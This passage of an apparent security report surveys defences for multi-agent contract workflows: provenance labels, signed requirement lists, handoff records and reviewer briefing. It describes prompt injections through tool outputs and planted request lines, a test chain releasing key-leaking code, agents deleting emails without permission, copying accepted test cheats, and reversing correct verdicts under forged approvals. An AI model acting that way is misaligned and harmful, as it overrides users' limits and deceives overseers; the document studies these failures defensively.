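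SEAgent caused only two false denials on API-Bank, a benchmark of 214 tasks with 52 tools. Both were in tasks that used at least three tools, and in each the agent had consulted Wikipedia, which was labelled untrusted, before it tried to record health data or book an appointment. Performance suffered more in a second test with the memory component, which carries information from one request to the next. Average correctness was 68.29%, compared with 72.97% for an unprotected agent. Ji and colleagues call the difference modest, but in tasks with two tools correctness fell from 74.39% to 50.00%. They also ran 60 travel and mortgage tasks with teams of nine and five agents, but enforced no policies in those runs, so they did not measure a false denial rate for a chain of agents.

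A company would have to change parts of this design. SEAgent allows any action that no policy matches, whereas a contract system should refuse by default. When a policy requires the user's consent, the user can permanently allow that pattern, so the control is no longer mandatory in the strict sense. A single label for the tool that reads the repository would not distinguish the company's standard terms from the supplier's attachment, so in a document chain the labels need to be on the documents.

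#### SPA

SPA (August 2026) checks a complete plan before any of it runs. The planning model receives the user's request, the available tools and short descriptions of stored results, but no document contents. It writes a plan using six kinds of step. Program code then computes the label that every value will have and rejects the plan if any step would break a rule. SPA allows only one attempt, because the model could otherwise keep adjusting an unsafe plan until it passed.

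SPA's labels also cover decisions, which FIDES does not address. If the plan sends a notice only when an untrusted email contains a certain date, the notice counts as untrusted, even if the company wrote every word of it. Stored results also keep their labels. In Girrens and Wang's example, an agent saves an invoice with an attacker's account number on Monday, and on Tuesday the user asks the agent to pay it. SPA restores the untrusted label when it retrieves the invoice, so a payment tool that requires trusted input rejects the account number. The same mechanism would help when an author agent drafts next year's contract from this year's archived one.

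Girrens and Wang tested SPA with gpt-5.4-nano, a small model, on AgentDojo's 97 tasks and 949 attack runs. The label checks lowered the attack success rate from 0.4% to 0%, but they also lowered the task completion rate in runs without an attack from 53.0% to 29.0%. About 53% of all runs ended when the checks rejected the plan, typically because it passed untrusted tool output to a tool that required more trusted input. In a version that spread each task over several requests, the checks lowered completion from 62.5% to 35.3% and attack success from 0.3% to 0.2%.

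So the label checks stopped four attacks and reduced the number of completed tasks by almost half. Most of the protection apparently came from planning before reading, although Girrens and Wang didn't run an ordinary agent for comparison. But the test probably understates the value of the labels because, as Girrens and Wang acknowledge, its attacks only weakly represent the threat of stored text that causes harm during a later request, such as Tuesday's payment.

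These losses in utility are hard to compare across systems. Costa and colleagues compared FIDES with a basic planner under the same checks, so FIDES could score higher than its baseline. Girrens and Wang compared SPA with a version of itself that had no checks. Ji and colleagues measured SEAgent's loss on API-Bank rather than on AgentDojo, where SPA's loss was large.

### When labels rise until the work stops

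SPA's losses illustrate the main objection to labels. A language model mixes everything in its context, and nobody can yet reliably trace which input shaped which sentence. A cautious system must therefore give each output the combined label of everything the model has read. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls the result label explosion, where all data ends up with every label, so the labels no longer distinguish anything. In *APPA*, a label records who may read the data and how trusted it is. Each action can only remove readers or lower trust, so the restrictions never loosen without an exception. A legal agent that keeps its context all day would review its tenth contract under the restrictions of the previous nine.

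*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) simulates how far a better arrangement of agents can slow the spread of restrictions. The simulation used random tasks made up of interdependent tool calls, with two secrecy levels and no language model. It measured lost utility as the share of calls that introduce secret data or run after the agent has been exposed to it. In most of the tests, five agents shared 20 calls. When four of the calls were secret, sending everything through a central coordinator raised the loss by about 5 percentage points compared with direct contact between the agents that needed each other's results. Arranging the agents in a ring raised it by about 3 points.

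The coordinator causes problems because it acquires the label of everything it forwards. In the contract chain, the workflow tool can avoid this by directing each agent to the document it should open, without passing the text through another model.

#### Separate contexts

Separate contexts can limit how far labels spread, provided that each one starts empty. The legal agent should therefore start each contract with an empty context. In Gregory and colleagues' simulation, dividing the same calls among more agents, from five up to 20, lowered the loss. Assigning the secret calls to a few particular agents lowered it further in every arrangement.

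More agents also mean more connections to monitor. If every agent can contact every other, five agents have 10 connections and 20 have 190. There are also more handoffs, which is where the chains in EntCollabBench lost much of their accuracy. Even with the best possible connections, secret labels still spread in the simulation, so Gregory and colleagues conclude that a system also needs declassification.

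#### Finer labels

FIDES can label individual fields of a tool result, so a supplier's record could contain a trusted supplier number and an untrusted comment. These separate labels work as long as the fields stay apart. Once a model has read both fields, the system needs a way to estimate which of them influenced the output.

*Sightline* (2026) makes such estimates and keeps only the labels of inputs estimated to have flowed into a call. With an agent based on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, it removed 50.0% of the unnecessary labels, with misses in 3.9% of episodes. No attack call got past its trust policy in that test. But the method replaces a guarantee with an estimate. A company might accept that for deciding which internal drafts need a second look, but probably not for deciding whether a price list may be sent outside the company.

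#### Limiting what each role may see

The third approach is to keep material away from agents that don't need it. *Artificial Organisations* (Waites, 2026) describes a writing system in which a Composer drafts a text, a Corroborator checks it against the sources, and a Critic judges the argument without seeing the sources. The Critic has no tool that can fetch them, so no instruction can make it read them. Waites separates the roles this way to keep the review independent, since a reviewer who knows that evidence exists may not notice that the draft fails to present it. The separation also limits the labels an agent picks up, because a Critic that never opens a confidential source takes on only the draft's label.

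Over 474 tasks with Claude 4.5 models, the Corroborator judged that 381 of 733 drafts contained at least one unsupported claim. Completed tasks took 4.3 rounds on average and cost $0.29 each. The study observed a working system without an attacker or a control group, and the verdicts came from another model. The system also drafted the paper about itself, under Waites's direction. The study shows that a company can run a document chain with restricted views cheaply, but not that the restrictions made the documents better or safer.

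A reviewer can't notice a conflict with a document it isn't allowed to open, so at least one other reviewer has to see that document. The restriction also has to start with the author, since a draft that quotes a secret reveals it to every later reader.

For the amendment, that means removing the author agent's access to the price list again. The finance agent can compare the prices instead and put its reasons in a confidential note that isn't part of the contract. The draft then contains only text that the supplier was already entitled to read, so the legal agent can open it and nobody has to declassify it.

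The draft is still untrusted because the proposal came from outside. The company can reduce how much of it is untrusted by having a separate model extract only the price, quantities and dates from the supplier's email. The author agent then writes the amendment from the company's own template, without ever reading the email. Only the extracted values come from the supplier, and program code can compare them with the original contract before the company endorses them.

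## Passing work to the next agent without losing or changing the requirements

Labels record where a text came from and who may read it, but not what the contract has to achieve. Suppose the buyer who handles the €40,000 amendment sets three conditions: the total may not exceed €40,000, payment stays due after 60 days, and the supplier's liability does not change from the current contract. The author agent reads these conditions, but the permission table lets the reviewing agents read only the contract and a few reference documents. They learn of a condition only if the author agent's handoff mentions it.

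Suppose the required payment term is 60 days, but the draft makes payment due after 30, and the legal agent passes it because nothing in the handoff contradicts that. The author agent may have left out the payment term when it summarized the conditions in one sentence, or a compromised component may have changed 60 to 30 along the way. The contract contains the same error in both cases, but the remedies differ. Listing each condition separately makes an omission easier to notice, but doesn't prevent an attacker from forging the list. A digital signature exposes the forgery, but doesn't show whether the list was complete when it was signed.

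### How requirements get lost without an attacker

Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Without Rules*, measured what agents leave out when they summarise. They wrote 36 office scenarios in which an agent had to pass on facts together with restrictions on their use, for example that a detail was for the scheduler only. A model scored how well the facts and the restrictions survived, from 0 (lost) to 1 (intact). With GPT-5-mini, the restrictions scored 0.95 in ordinary handoffs and 0.69 when the summary was limited to 25 words. The facts scored at least 0.99 in both cases. DeepSeek-R1-32B, an open model, showed the same pattern. A summary that has lost its restrictions is hard to distrust because it still contains all the names and dates.

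The same thing can happen inside a single agent when its history grows too long and the system replaces it with a summary. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent based on gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until told. In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before the summary. Afterwards it deleted emails without permission in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had dropped the instruction. In their wider tests, the usual ways of shortening a history kept 17% of such instructions on average, while a small model that copied them into a separate list kept over 90%. A system that runs a legal agent on a long contract should therefore store the buyer's conditions outside the text it summarises.

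A lost fact can also make a chain of agents too strict. *Governance at the Boundary* (Li and Wang, 2026) simulated a bank's checks on its customers. With Qwen2.5-32B, a pipeline of three agents lost 9 of the 16 relevant facts that had to cross two handoffs, and a coordinator with sub-agents lost 22 of 26. The chain missed a real concern when the lost fact was a warning sign, and raised a false alarm when the lost fact would have cleared the customer. The stronger gpt-4.1-mini lost only 1 of 30 in the pipeline and 1 of 18 with the coordinator. The counts are small, and hardly any run handled its whole case correctly, so the loss rates may not carry over to better systems.

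### What structured fields add

Putting requirements in fixed fields does little on its own to preserve them. In *Facts Without Rules*, GPT-5-mini kept restrictions slightly less well in typed fields than in free text (0.94 against 0.98), while DeepSeek-R1-32B kept them slightly better (0.83 against 0.78). Explicit wording mattered more. GPT-5-mini disclosed a secret in 35 of 48 outputs when the handoff vaguely asked for discretion, but in only 2 when it stated that the item was confidential. When the researchers added a field that correctly listed who could read each fact, disclosures fell to 0 of 48, but when they reversed the entries, disclosures rose to 44.

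Fields are better at preserving a judgment an agent has already made. In *LaunderBench*, Jiao, Liao and Sun (2026) gave models several web pages that repeated one claim from a single weak source. Asked directly, GPT-4o recognised the problem in 97 of 100 cases. It then wrote a briefing, and a second step that answered from the briefing alone presented the claim as established in 76 of 100 cases. When the briefing included GPT-4o's own label for the source, this fell to 3 of 100.

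This matters for the amendment if the draft includes a claim that outside lawyers have cleared it. The legal agent may notice that the claim comes only from the supplier and still write a note that leads the next agent to believe it. A field for the claim's source would preserve that doubt, but it would also pass on any mistake in the field. When Jiao and colleagues supplied a wrong label, the answering models repeated the error in 159 of 164 cases.

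### A signed list of requirements

*Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, November 2026) compares these forms of handoff with a digitally signed list. Its 48 synthetic tasks concern IT access, finance approvals and new vendors. In each task, the agents choose three settings, such as whether a vendor gets remote access. The request contains two mandatory requirements, some preferences, six irrelevant sentences and a withdrawn draft that looks like a rule. An agent that loses one particular requirement and simply follows the preferences will always break that requirement.

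Only one agent, the orchestrator, reads the request. It writes a handoff, which a relay delivers to two workers and a merger. Each worker proposes the settings it is responsible for, and the merger combines them into a decision. In some versions, the decision must then pass a check. If the decision fails, the merger gets one chance to correct it, and if the corrected decision also fails, the system refuses to act.

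For the signed list, the orchestrator copies each requirement word for word and adds a formula that a program can evaluate. For the buyer's payment condition, this could be

payment term = 60 days.

Ordinary code discards any item whose quotation does not appear in the request or whose formula is invalid. It signs the remaining items with a key that no model sees. Code verifies the signature on receipt and later evaluates every formula on the final decision.

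Chen and colleagues ran six versions of the pipeline under five conditions with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, for a total of 1,440 runs. The table covers five of the versions and gives the share of unsafe commits, which are decisions the system carried out even though they broke a requirement in the original request.

| Condition | Free text | Structured fields | Fields, model checks | Unsigned list, program checks | Signed list, program checks |
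|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No interference | 62.5% | 56.2% | 18.8% | 14.6% | 14.6% |
| Relay shortens the handoff | 75.0% | 56.2% | 16.7% | 14.6% | 14.6% |
| Relay alters a requirement | 91.7% | 91.7% | 52.1% | 79.2% | 0.0% |
| A tool result falsely reports a revision | 75.0% | 64.6% | 16.7% | 14.6% | 14.6% |
| A note tells the merger that a requirement is optional | 60.4% | 52.1% | 18.8% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

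Across the three attacks in the lower rows, unsafe commits fell from 69.4% with structured fields to 9.0% with the signed list. The signature made a difference only when the relay altered a requirement, and in the other rows the protection came from the program check. When the relay did alter a requirement, the unsigned list gave little protection because the program checked the decision against the forged formula.

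The signed list made the system refuse more often but did not improve the agents' decisions. Without interference, the signed list and the structured fields each led to a correct decision in 43.8% of runs. With the signed list, the system refused to act in another 39.6% of runs, and when the relay altered a requirement, it refused in 97.9% and completed none. Refusal is a good outcome for a contract if someone is there to deal with it, but it also lets an attacker delay the amendment.

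#### A program or a model as the checker

Chen and colleagues also gave a language model the same list as the program and had it check the same decisions. In the runs with a false tool result or a misleading note to the merger, 61 first decisions broke a requirement. The program caught 78.7% of them and the model 59.0%. The model also raised far more false alarms. A stronger model or a better prompt might narrow the gap. The comparison is also based almost entirely on Qwen3-8B's decisions, because the other models made too few that broke a requirement.

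The program missed violations only because its list was wrong. Most often, the orchestrator had listed a preference as a requirement. In the sixth version, the researchers supplied a correct list, and there were no unsafe commits under any of the five conditions.

The program runs in microseconds. Averaged over all conditions, the signed version used 1.25 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process) as plain structured fields, and the version in which a model did the checking used 1.51 times as many.

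#### Results with other models

The benefit was narrower with gpt-oss-20b and gemma-4-12b, which Chen and colleagues tested on 36 tasks each. When the relay altered a requirement, structured fields led to unsafe commits in 83.3% and 100% of runs, and the signed list again led to none. Without interference, the models broke a requirement in only 2.8% and 8.3% of runs with structured fields. The signed list raised these rates to 11.1% and 16.7%, because the program enforced items that the orchestrator had extracted wrongly. In 8 of its 36 tasks, gpt-oss-20b produced no usable list. A trial of 12 tasks with GPT-5.6-luna, a low-cost OpenAI model, gave similar results. Nobody has run this test on a flagship model, but signing would probably help a capable one only against tampering.

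*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) found a similar limit in a six-agent pipeline that analysed financial documents using GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. Signing messages and recording their origin cut the success rate of injections between agents from 31% to 2.8%, but injections through tool outputs still succeeded 43% of the time. It is not clear why signing would stop a misled agent, since its key remains valid.

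*MIRROR* (2026) detects tampering without keys by sending fingerprints of a message over several routes and comparing them. This works only while most of the routes are uncompromised, and a company with one repository and one workflow tool may not have several independent routes.

### Text planted before signing

A signature protects a requirement only once someone has signed it, so Chen and colleagues attacked the step before signing. They added one line to the request that withdrew a requirement, rewrote it or instructed the orchestrator to leave it out. The rule that every item must quote the request did not block the added line, because that line was now part of the request.

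Unsafe commits with the signed list rose sharply in all three main models, and every one of them involved a list that was already corrupt when the code signed it. The researchers then designed a check for the extraction step and applied it to the recorded runs:

| Model | Unsafe, no attack | Unsafe, planted line | Unsafe, planted line, with extraction check | Legitimate requests refused by the check | Change in correct completions |
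|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14.6% | 37.5% | 0.0% | 45.8% | −8.3 points |
| gpt-oss-20b | 11.1% | 63.9% | 0.0% | 11.1% | −2.8 points |
| gemma-4-12b | 16.7% | 97.2% | 0.0% | 22.2% | 0.0 points |

The most useful part of the check searches the request for sentences containing words such as "must" or "only". If the list has no valid item for one of these sentences, the code does not sign. All 76 unsafe commits that the check prevented failed this test. Labelling the planted line as outside text did not change any results, because this test already caught the same cases.

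The refusal rates overstate how many correct decisions were lost to the check. With Qwen3-8B, the check refused 22 of 48 legitimate requests. Without the check, 7 of these would have ended in an unsafe commit and 11 would have failed anyway, so the chain lost 4 correct decisions.

The zeros in the table, however, look better than they are, because Chen and colleagues drew some of the check's word lists from the lines they had planted and did not test an attacker who rephrases those lines. David C's warning about filters for known bad phrases applies here too.

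They recommend extracting requirements only from text authenticated as the user's, or having the user confirm the list before the code signs it. For the amendment, the company can avoid extraction by having the buyer enter the three conditions in a form in the workflow tool, where code stores them. No model then has to find them in a text that also contains the supplier's words. The buyer could still paste a bad condition from the supplier's email into the form, but a person can see that mistake.

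### Going back to the original request

The reviewing agents then need read access to that form, which the permission table did not give them. The alternative is to send the conditions with each handoff. *MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on 600 office tasks that involve no attacker. Each task requires preparatory work and reserves certain actions for later approval, such as preparing a batch of payments without paying it.

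In hierarchies of agents, more than seven in ten losses of a restriction occurred at the first handoff, where the leading agent restated the task. Even when a strong model, GPT-5.6 Sol, filled every role, the restriction was weaker or missing for the acting agent in 44.7% of runs. Sol still did something forbidden in only 1.0% of the tasks it handled in hierarchies, but the figure was 24.9% when Sol led and the cheaper GPT-5.4 Nano carried out the work. A company that tests its chain with a careful model and later switches the reviewers to a cheap one may therefore discover that its handoffs were already losing restrictions.

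Xu and colleagues tried two defences. In the first, a separate agent turned the original request into rules stored outside the chain, and a monitor checked every action against them. This reduced forbidden actions with every combination of models and changed the share of completed tasks by at most 4.5 percentage points. In the second, each agent passed the rules on and could narrow but not widen them. This eliminated forbidden actions but blocked up to 54.5% of the necessary calls, because agents could not foresee what later agents would need. Like delegated rights, rules that can only be narrowed work better when an agent calls a helper than when it hands the work on.

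The main tests automatically approved every confirmation request, so a person might have refused some of the forbidden actions that still occurred under the first defence. That defence also treats the original request as trusted, so it would not stop an instruction planted there.

For the amendment, the conditions should stay in one place in the repository, where only the buyer can change them and every reviewer can read them. This removes most opportunities to alter them during handoffs. A record is still worth signing when it leaves the repository, for example through a message queue or another company's system.

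### A handoff record for the amendment

*Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a handoff between engineering agents include a fixed reference to the exact version, what changed, and which observations remain unresolved. The receiving agent must still verify that it has the right object, even if it has been told that the previous step is complete. This is a design, not a test result, but it fits contracts well.

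Suppose the legal agent has sent back version 2 of the amendment because payment was due after 30 days, and the author agent now hands over version 3. The record identifies the version by its digest, a short code that a program computes from the file and that changes if anyone changes the text. (An approval can later refer to the same digest.)

| Field | Entry | What the receiver must check again |
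|---|---|---|
| Document and version | Contract amendment, version 3, with its digest | Code recomputes the digest from the file in the repository |
| Sender | Author agent | Code verifies the sender's account, and the signature if the record has left the repository |
| Receiver | Legal agent | Code refuses the record if another agent presents it |
| Change since version 2 | Payment term, from 30 to 60 days | Code lists every difference, and the legal agent reads them all |
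| Requirement 1 | Total of at most €40,000. Source: buyer's form, condition 1 | Code adds up the price table |
| Requirement 2 | Payment due after 60 days. Source: buyer's form, condition 2 | Code compares the payment term, and the legal agent looks for clauses that override it |
| Requirement 3 | Liability as in the current contract. Source: buyer's form, condition 3 | The legal agent compares both liability clauses |
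| Open objections | Legal agent, on version 2: payment due after 30 days. The author agent reports a correction | The legal agent decides whether to close the objection |

The workflow tool fills in most of this record. It enters the version, sender and receiver, and copies the requirements from the buyer's form along with their source. The author agent writes only its description of the change and its reply to the objection, and the legal agent can compare both with the file. Only the agent that raised an objection, or a human, may close it. Otherwise the author agent could close an objection by reporting it as resolved.

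Requirement 3 has no formula. Chen and colleagues tested only requirements that a program can evaluate, and they acknowledge that many business requirements cannot be evaluated this way. The record can give the legal agent the condition and its source, but the agent still has to read the clause correctly.

If the digest or the signature does not match, the workflow tool should stop the handoff and alert a person. If the author agent sent the record again, it would travel the same route, and whatever altered the first copy may alter the second.

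## Why a reviewing agent passes a document it should stop

The legal agent can pass a bad contract even when a good handoff record gives it the right version of the amendment and the buyer's conditions. It may miss the problem, for example because it never compares the payment term with a clause near the end that shortens it. Or it may see that the supplier's liability has changed and pass the amendment anyway, because the draft states that outside lawyers have cleared it. A better checklist or more documents can help an agent that misses problems, but they help less when the agent has found the problem and defers to someone else's supposed judgment.

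*TRACE* (2026), a paper on tracing agents' errors back to what they had in view, describes an invented case in which an agent misses a problem while handling a $45,000 invoice. The supplier's record has a field requiring procurement review, but the agent's outdated written procedure doesn't mention that field. The agent notes that the supplier is approved and low-risk, and moves on.

In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) measured how often reviewing agents defer to a claimed expert verdict. They gave four models tools to inspect work that other agents had finished, such as a database or a set of files, and asked whether it met the task's requirements. They then repeated the review with one added sentence falsely stating that an expert had already reached the opposite verdict. The added sentence overturned up to 40% of a reviewer's correct verdicts, depending on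 the model and the type of task.

A panel of three models then compared each overturned verdict with the same reviewer's work without the false note. Some reviewers had stopped searching early, and some had invented evidence. But in 67% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's cases and 75% of Claude Opus 4.7's, the reviewer had investigated as it had without the note, reached the right conclusion and then reversed it to match the note. The two Claude models followed the note slightly more often when they had investigated for longer, so telling reviewers to investigate more may not help.

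False notes can also block good work. On four of the five task sets, a false note saying the work had failed overturned more correct verdicts than one saying it had passed.

### The RELAY-1 experiment

In July 2026, Sidot tested a whole chain of agents in an experiment called RELAY-1, reported in *They'll Verify. They Just Won't Act* (2026). Five agents handled software changes, each running on a different model from one of three providers. GPT-4o-mini sorted incoming requests, Mistral Small wrote the code, Claude Haiku 4.5 scanned it for security problems, GPT-4o reviewed it, and Mistral Large approved and released it. The experiment had 280 runs, all with synthetic data.

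In the main conditions, an outsider requested a feature that supposedly collected usage statistics but would have sent the system's secret keys to an outside address. Some requests also falsely claimed that the security team had approved the feature. No part of the chain checked that claim against a record of real approvals, which would have exposed it.

The scanning agent passed about 80% of the changes whose requests falsely claimed an earlier review. Approval notes cited this supposed review, and one reviewer mentioned the secret data in the same note that approved the change.

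The chain released code that would leak the secrets in far fewer runs. With the scanning agent in place, it did so in 4 of 40 runs (10%), partly because the developer agent sometimes wrote a harmless version of the feature. Without the scanning agent, the share rose to between 35% and 55%. The 55% figure comes from 11 of 20 runs, so the true rate could plausibly be between a third and three quarters.

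Sidot treats the false approval as the decisive factor, but the end results are weak evidence for that. With the scanning agent in place, a cruder request without the false approval succeeded in 2 of 40 runs, compared with four successes for the request that included it, and that difference could easily be chance. Brown and colleagues' test is more convincing on this point because it changed only one sentence.

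RELAY-1 also contradicted some of Sidot's expectations. Sidot had expected the first agent to reveal its instructions, which an attacker could then imitate. It revealed nothing in 40 attempts, but the attack worked without the instructions. Sidot had also expected the scanning agent to make no difference. It made a considerable difference even though it blocked only about one change in five, partly because the developer agent cleaned up its code after a warning. An unreliable reviewing agent may therefore still be worth keeping.

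Sidot works for Senthex, a security vendor, and recommends a control that tracks where a request came from. RELAY-1 did not test that control. The experiment used one scenario and models that were small or old by mid-2026, so its rates are weak evidence about contracts, but the underlying weakness probably affects them too. A pattern detector flagged none of 40 changes because the code was well formed and only its purpose was harmful. A clause that caps the supplier's liability is also ordinary, and it is wrong in this amendment only because the buyer never agreed to it.

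*The Follow-Up Effect* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested a task closer to document work. The reviewing models judged 130 insurance, university and bank requests that each lacked one required piece of evidence, so all of them should have been refused. When the customer's note contained a forged supervisor approval, Seed-2.0-Mini approved 42.1% of the requests with its reasoning mode on and 3.6% with it off. GPT-6.1-Sol approved none.

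Pleas, arguments and insults had little effect on the reviewing agent, but an invented fact that supplied the missing information often persuaded it to approve. Yao and colleagues sent the same claim either inside the request or as a separate message after a neutral reply from the reviewer. The separate message got more approvals in six of seven model settings, by up to 43 percentage points, and a repeat test confirmed the difference in four of them. If the legal agent objects to a missing insurance certificate and the supplier replies that it is now attached, the workflow tool should therefore check that the file exists before the agent reads the reply.

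### Do agents leave the checking to others?

People are less likely to step in when others could do so, which psychologists call the bystander effect. To test for it in agents, Sidot told each checking agent either that it was the only security control or that it was one of several. The scanning agent blocked 41% of changes when told it was the only control and 30% when told it was one of several (p = 0.25, so chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in four). The other two checking agents showed smaller gaps in the same direction. Sidot estimates that settling the question would take about 300 runs per condition.

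*Audit Without Verification* (Arslan, 2026) tested GPT-4.1 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 on a simulated supply chain of six agents, with 345,600 requests to each model. Arslan had predicted that describing responsibility as shared would suppress warnings more as the chain involved more companies, but neither model showed this pattern.

Reviewing agents seem to be influenced more by what they believe other agents have concluded than by the presence of other agents. In *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Shehata and Li, 2026), telling models that one other auditor would check their answers changed accuracy by at most 4 percentage points in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset. Showing GPT-5.4 a wrong answer that several auditors had supposedly agreed on lowered its accuracy from 100% to 23% on one dataset. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was unaffected, but in Brown and colleagues' tests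 it reversed 18% of its correct verdicts when given a false expert verdict. A company therefore can't rely on one benchmark to choose a reviewer that resists pressure.

The strongest evidence for a bystander effect comes from Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*. They had Claude models write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, either as a single agent or as a manager with eight programmers. The instructions set a safety goal and a cost goal, and no program could meet both. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases detected was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. Teams were less likely to test the finished program or to fix the harm they found, and these differences accounted statistically for most of the gap. The gap varied widely, though, and on a second task the same model's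 team did almost as well as the single agent.

Srinivasan and colleagues then added reviewers in three arrangements, with and without instructions to focus on safety. None reliably closed the gap. The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of the whole program's safety and give every agent a written safety specification.

These results are compatible with the weak effects in the other tests. Sidot and Arslan changed what agents read about responsibility, whereas Srinivasan and colleagues divided the work so that each programmer handled only a piece. The contract chain also divides its work. If a clause lowers the price in return for access to customer data, the finance agent may see a good price and the legal agent a valid clause, while the security agent looks only at the list of systems. The company should make one reviewer, probably the legal agent, responsible for the whole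 contract. In the programming experiment, the responsible agent could edit any file. Here it should only be able to send the draft back, to preserve separation of duties, but nobody has tested that weaker version.

### Shortcuts that spread

A reviewer may also lower its standards because it has seen others meet lower ones without consequences. The best evidence is *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, November 2026), which reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The rules required agents to report a faulty test and forbade tricks to pass it.

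Most experiments used GPT-5.6-luna. Working alone, 7% of its agents cheated. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% did.

Catching a cheat afterwards only partly stopped other agents from copying it. A note that an audit had reversed the acceptance lowered copying from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw the cheat in the shared record cheated too. After a warning from an honest agent, 20% of agents cheated if the record didn't show whether the cheat had been accepted, compared with 82% if it showed that it had. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

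Vaid suggests two explanations. An accepted cheat may look like permission, and it also shows the next agent how to cheat. The agents in these experiments were writing code, not reviewing it. If the effect carries over to reviews, permission is probably the reason, because a reviewer needs no special technique to pass a document. Suppose the finance agent stops adding up the price table and checks only the total, and the workflow tool accepts its verdicts. A legal agent that reads those verdicts may conclude that a quick look is enough.

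A reviewer should therefore not see how colleagues handled earlier contracts. It should also start each contract with an empty context, which the company needs anyway to stop labels from spreading. In Vaid's experiments, 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. If an audit later finds a shortcut, the company should probably move the record to a place where only people can read it. Vaid did not test whether removing a rejected cheat stops it from spreading.

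### How to brief a reviewing agent

The reviewer should not see claims of earlier approval unless the workflow tool has a record of that approval. *When AI Agrees Too Much* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) tested automated code reviewers and found that hiding the text submitters had attached to their changes let the reviewers catch the problems that text had made them miss. Blunt claims of authority, though, tended to make those reviewers suspicious. In the contract chain, program code can withhold cover notes and comments from the legal agent.

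Code can't hide a claim of earlier approval from the legal agent when the claim is in the contract itself, because the agent has to read everything the company will sign. The agent's brief therefore needs a sentence saying that no such claim in the document counts. Brown and colleagues tested a similar one-line instruction on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and it cut the share of correct verdicts that the false note overturned from 18% to 5%. It also cut the share of the reviewer's own mistakes that the true note corrected, from 30% to 12%. The instruction may work less well against other claims, because the researchers wrote it knowing what the false note would look like.

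The brief should also show where each piece of text came from and whether anyone has verified it. Labels alone are not enough, since every customer note in Yao and colleagues' test was already labeled "not a verified fact" and models still relied on some of them. A standing instruction that everything the customer writes is unverified worked better. For three of the four model families, it kept wrong approvals to 5.2% or less when the customer wrote back after a refusal. But it also made Claude Haiku 5.5 refuse more requests for which the verified records contained the missing evidence.

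*The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) found that models favoured the same kind of answer most when its label named an expert, less when it named an ordinary person, and least when it gave the source as unknown. The label on a document should therefore say "supplier, unverified" and leave out the writer's rank.

A reviewing agent can find far more errors when it reads the original documents instead of other agents' reports. Arslan asked an auditing model to find the step where a defect entered the supply chain. In cases where none of the agents' reports named the right step, the auditor found it 4.1% of the time from the reports and 60.3% of the time from the original records. Those figures are for reports by GPT-4.1 Mini, with the small model Qwen3-30B as the auditor. Deleting only the reports' stated conclusions raised the auditor's accuracy in these cases from 4.1% to 45.2%, but lowered it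 in cases where the reports had been right.

For the legal agent, the originals are the signed contract, the buyer's form and the supplier's email. A false claim would most likely come from the email, so code can extract its prices and dates and show the agent those instead of the full text.

Finally, the reviewer should state a finding for each criterion instead of one overall verdict. *A decision-basis contract for auditable LLM-assisted medical billing verification* (2026) has a model do this for each item on a bill. The model must say whether the medical record supports the item, contradicts it or lacks a required detail. For the amendment, the legal agent's findings might look like this:

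| Criterion | Finding | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Payment due after 60 days | Supported | Clause 4, and no other clause sets a payment date |
| Liability as in the current contract | Contradicted | Clause 9 caps liability, and the signed contract has no cap |
| Outside lawyers have cleared the draft, as it states | Required detail missing | The workflow tool has no record of this |
| No other department has to review the contract | Supported | The supplier's record, which code has copied into the brief, contains no such requirement |

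The last row is there because of cases like the $45,000 invoice, where the agent ignored a warning that its procedure didn't mention.

Requiring a reviewing agent to show what it checked has been the least effective measure against deference in tests. In Brown and colleagues' test, a checklist that required evidence for each criterion lowered the share of overturned verdicts only from 18% to 16%. In RELAY-1, asking the scanning agent to state what it had checked raised its blocking rate from 20% to 44%, but only when the agent believed it was the only control.

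The reviewing agent's findings may be more useful if the agent doesn't also give the verdict. In Brown and colleagues' checklist, the reviewer still gave the final verdict, so it could find a problem and pass the work anyway. The workflow tool could instead set the verdict from the findings and send the draft back whenever any finding is not "supported". To defer to the supposed lawyers, an agent would then have to misstate what clause 9 says, which a program or a person can check against the text. Nobody has yet tested this arrangement.

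## Choosing between sequential and parallel review

The legal, finance and security agents all have to judge the €40,000 amendment. In sequential review, they judge it one after another, and each usually sees what the earlier ones decided. In parallel review, all three start at the same time, and none sees another's verdict before giving its own. The workflow tool also needs a rule for turning three verdicts into one decision. It can require all three reviewers to pass the amendment (unanimity), require two of the three (a majority), or accept a single pass.

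### What each rule lets through and what it blocks

Suppose each reviewer misses a planted change 20% of the time and wrongly objects to a sound draft 5% of the time. If their errors are independent, a planted change gets past all three in 0.2³ = 0.8% of cases. A sound draft collects at least one objection in 1 − 0.95³ = 14.3% of cases. The same method gives the other two rows:

| Passes required | Lets a planted change through | Blocks a sound draft |
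|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.8% | 14.3% |
| Two of three | 10.4% | 0.7% |
| One | 48.8% | 0.01% |

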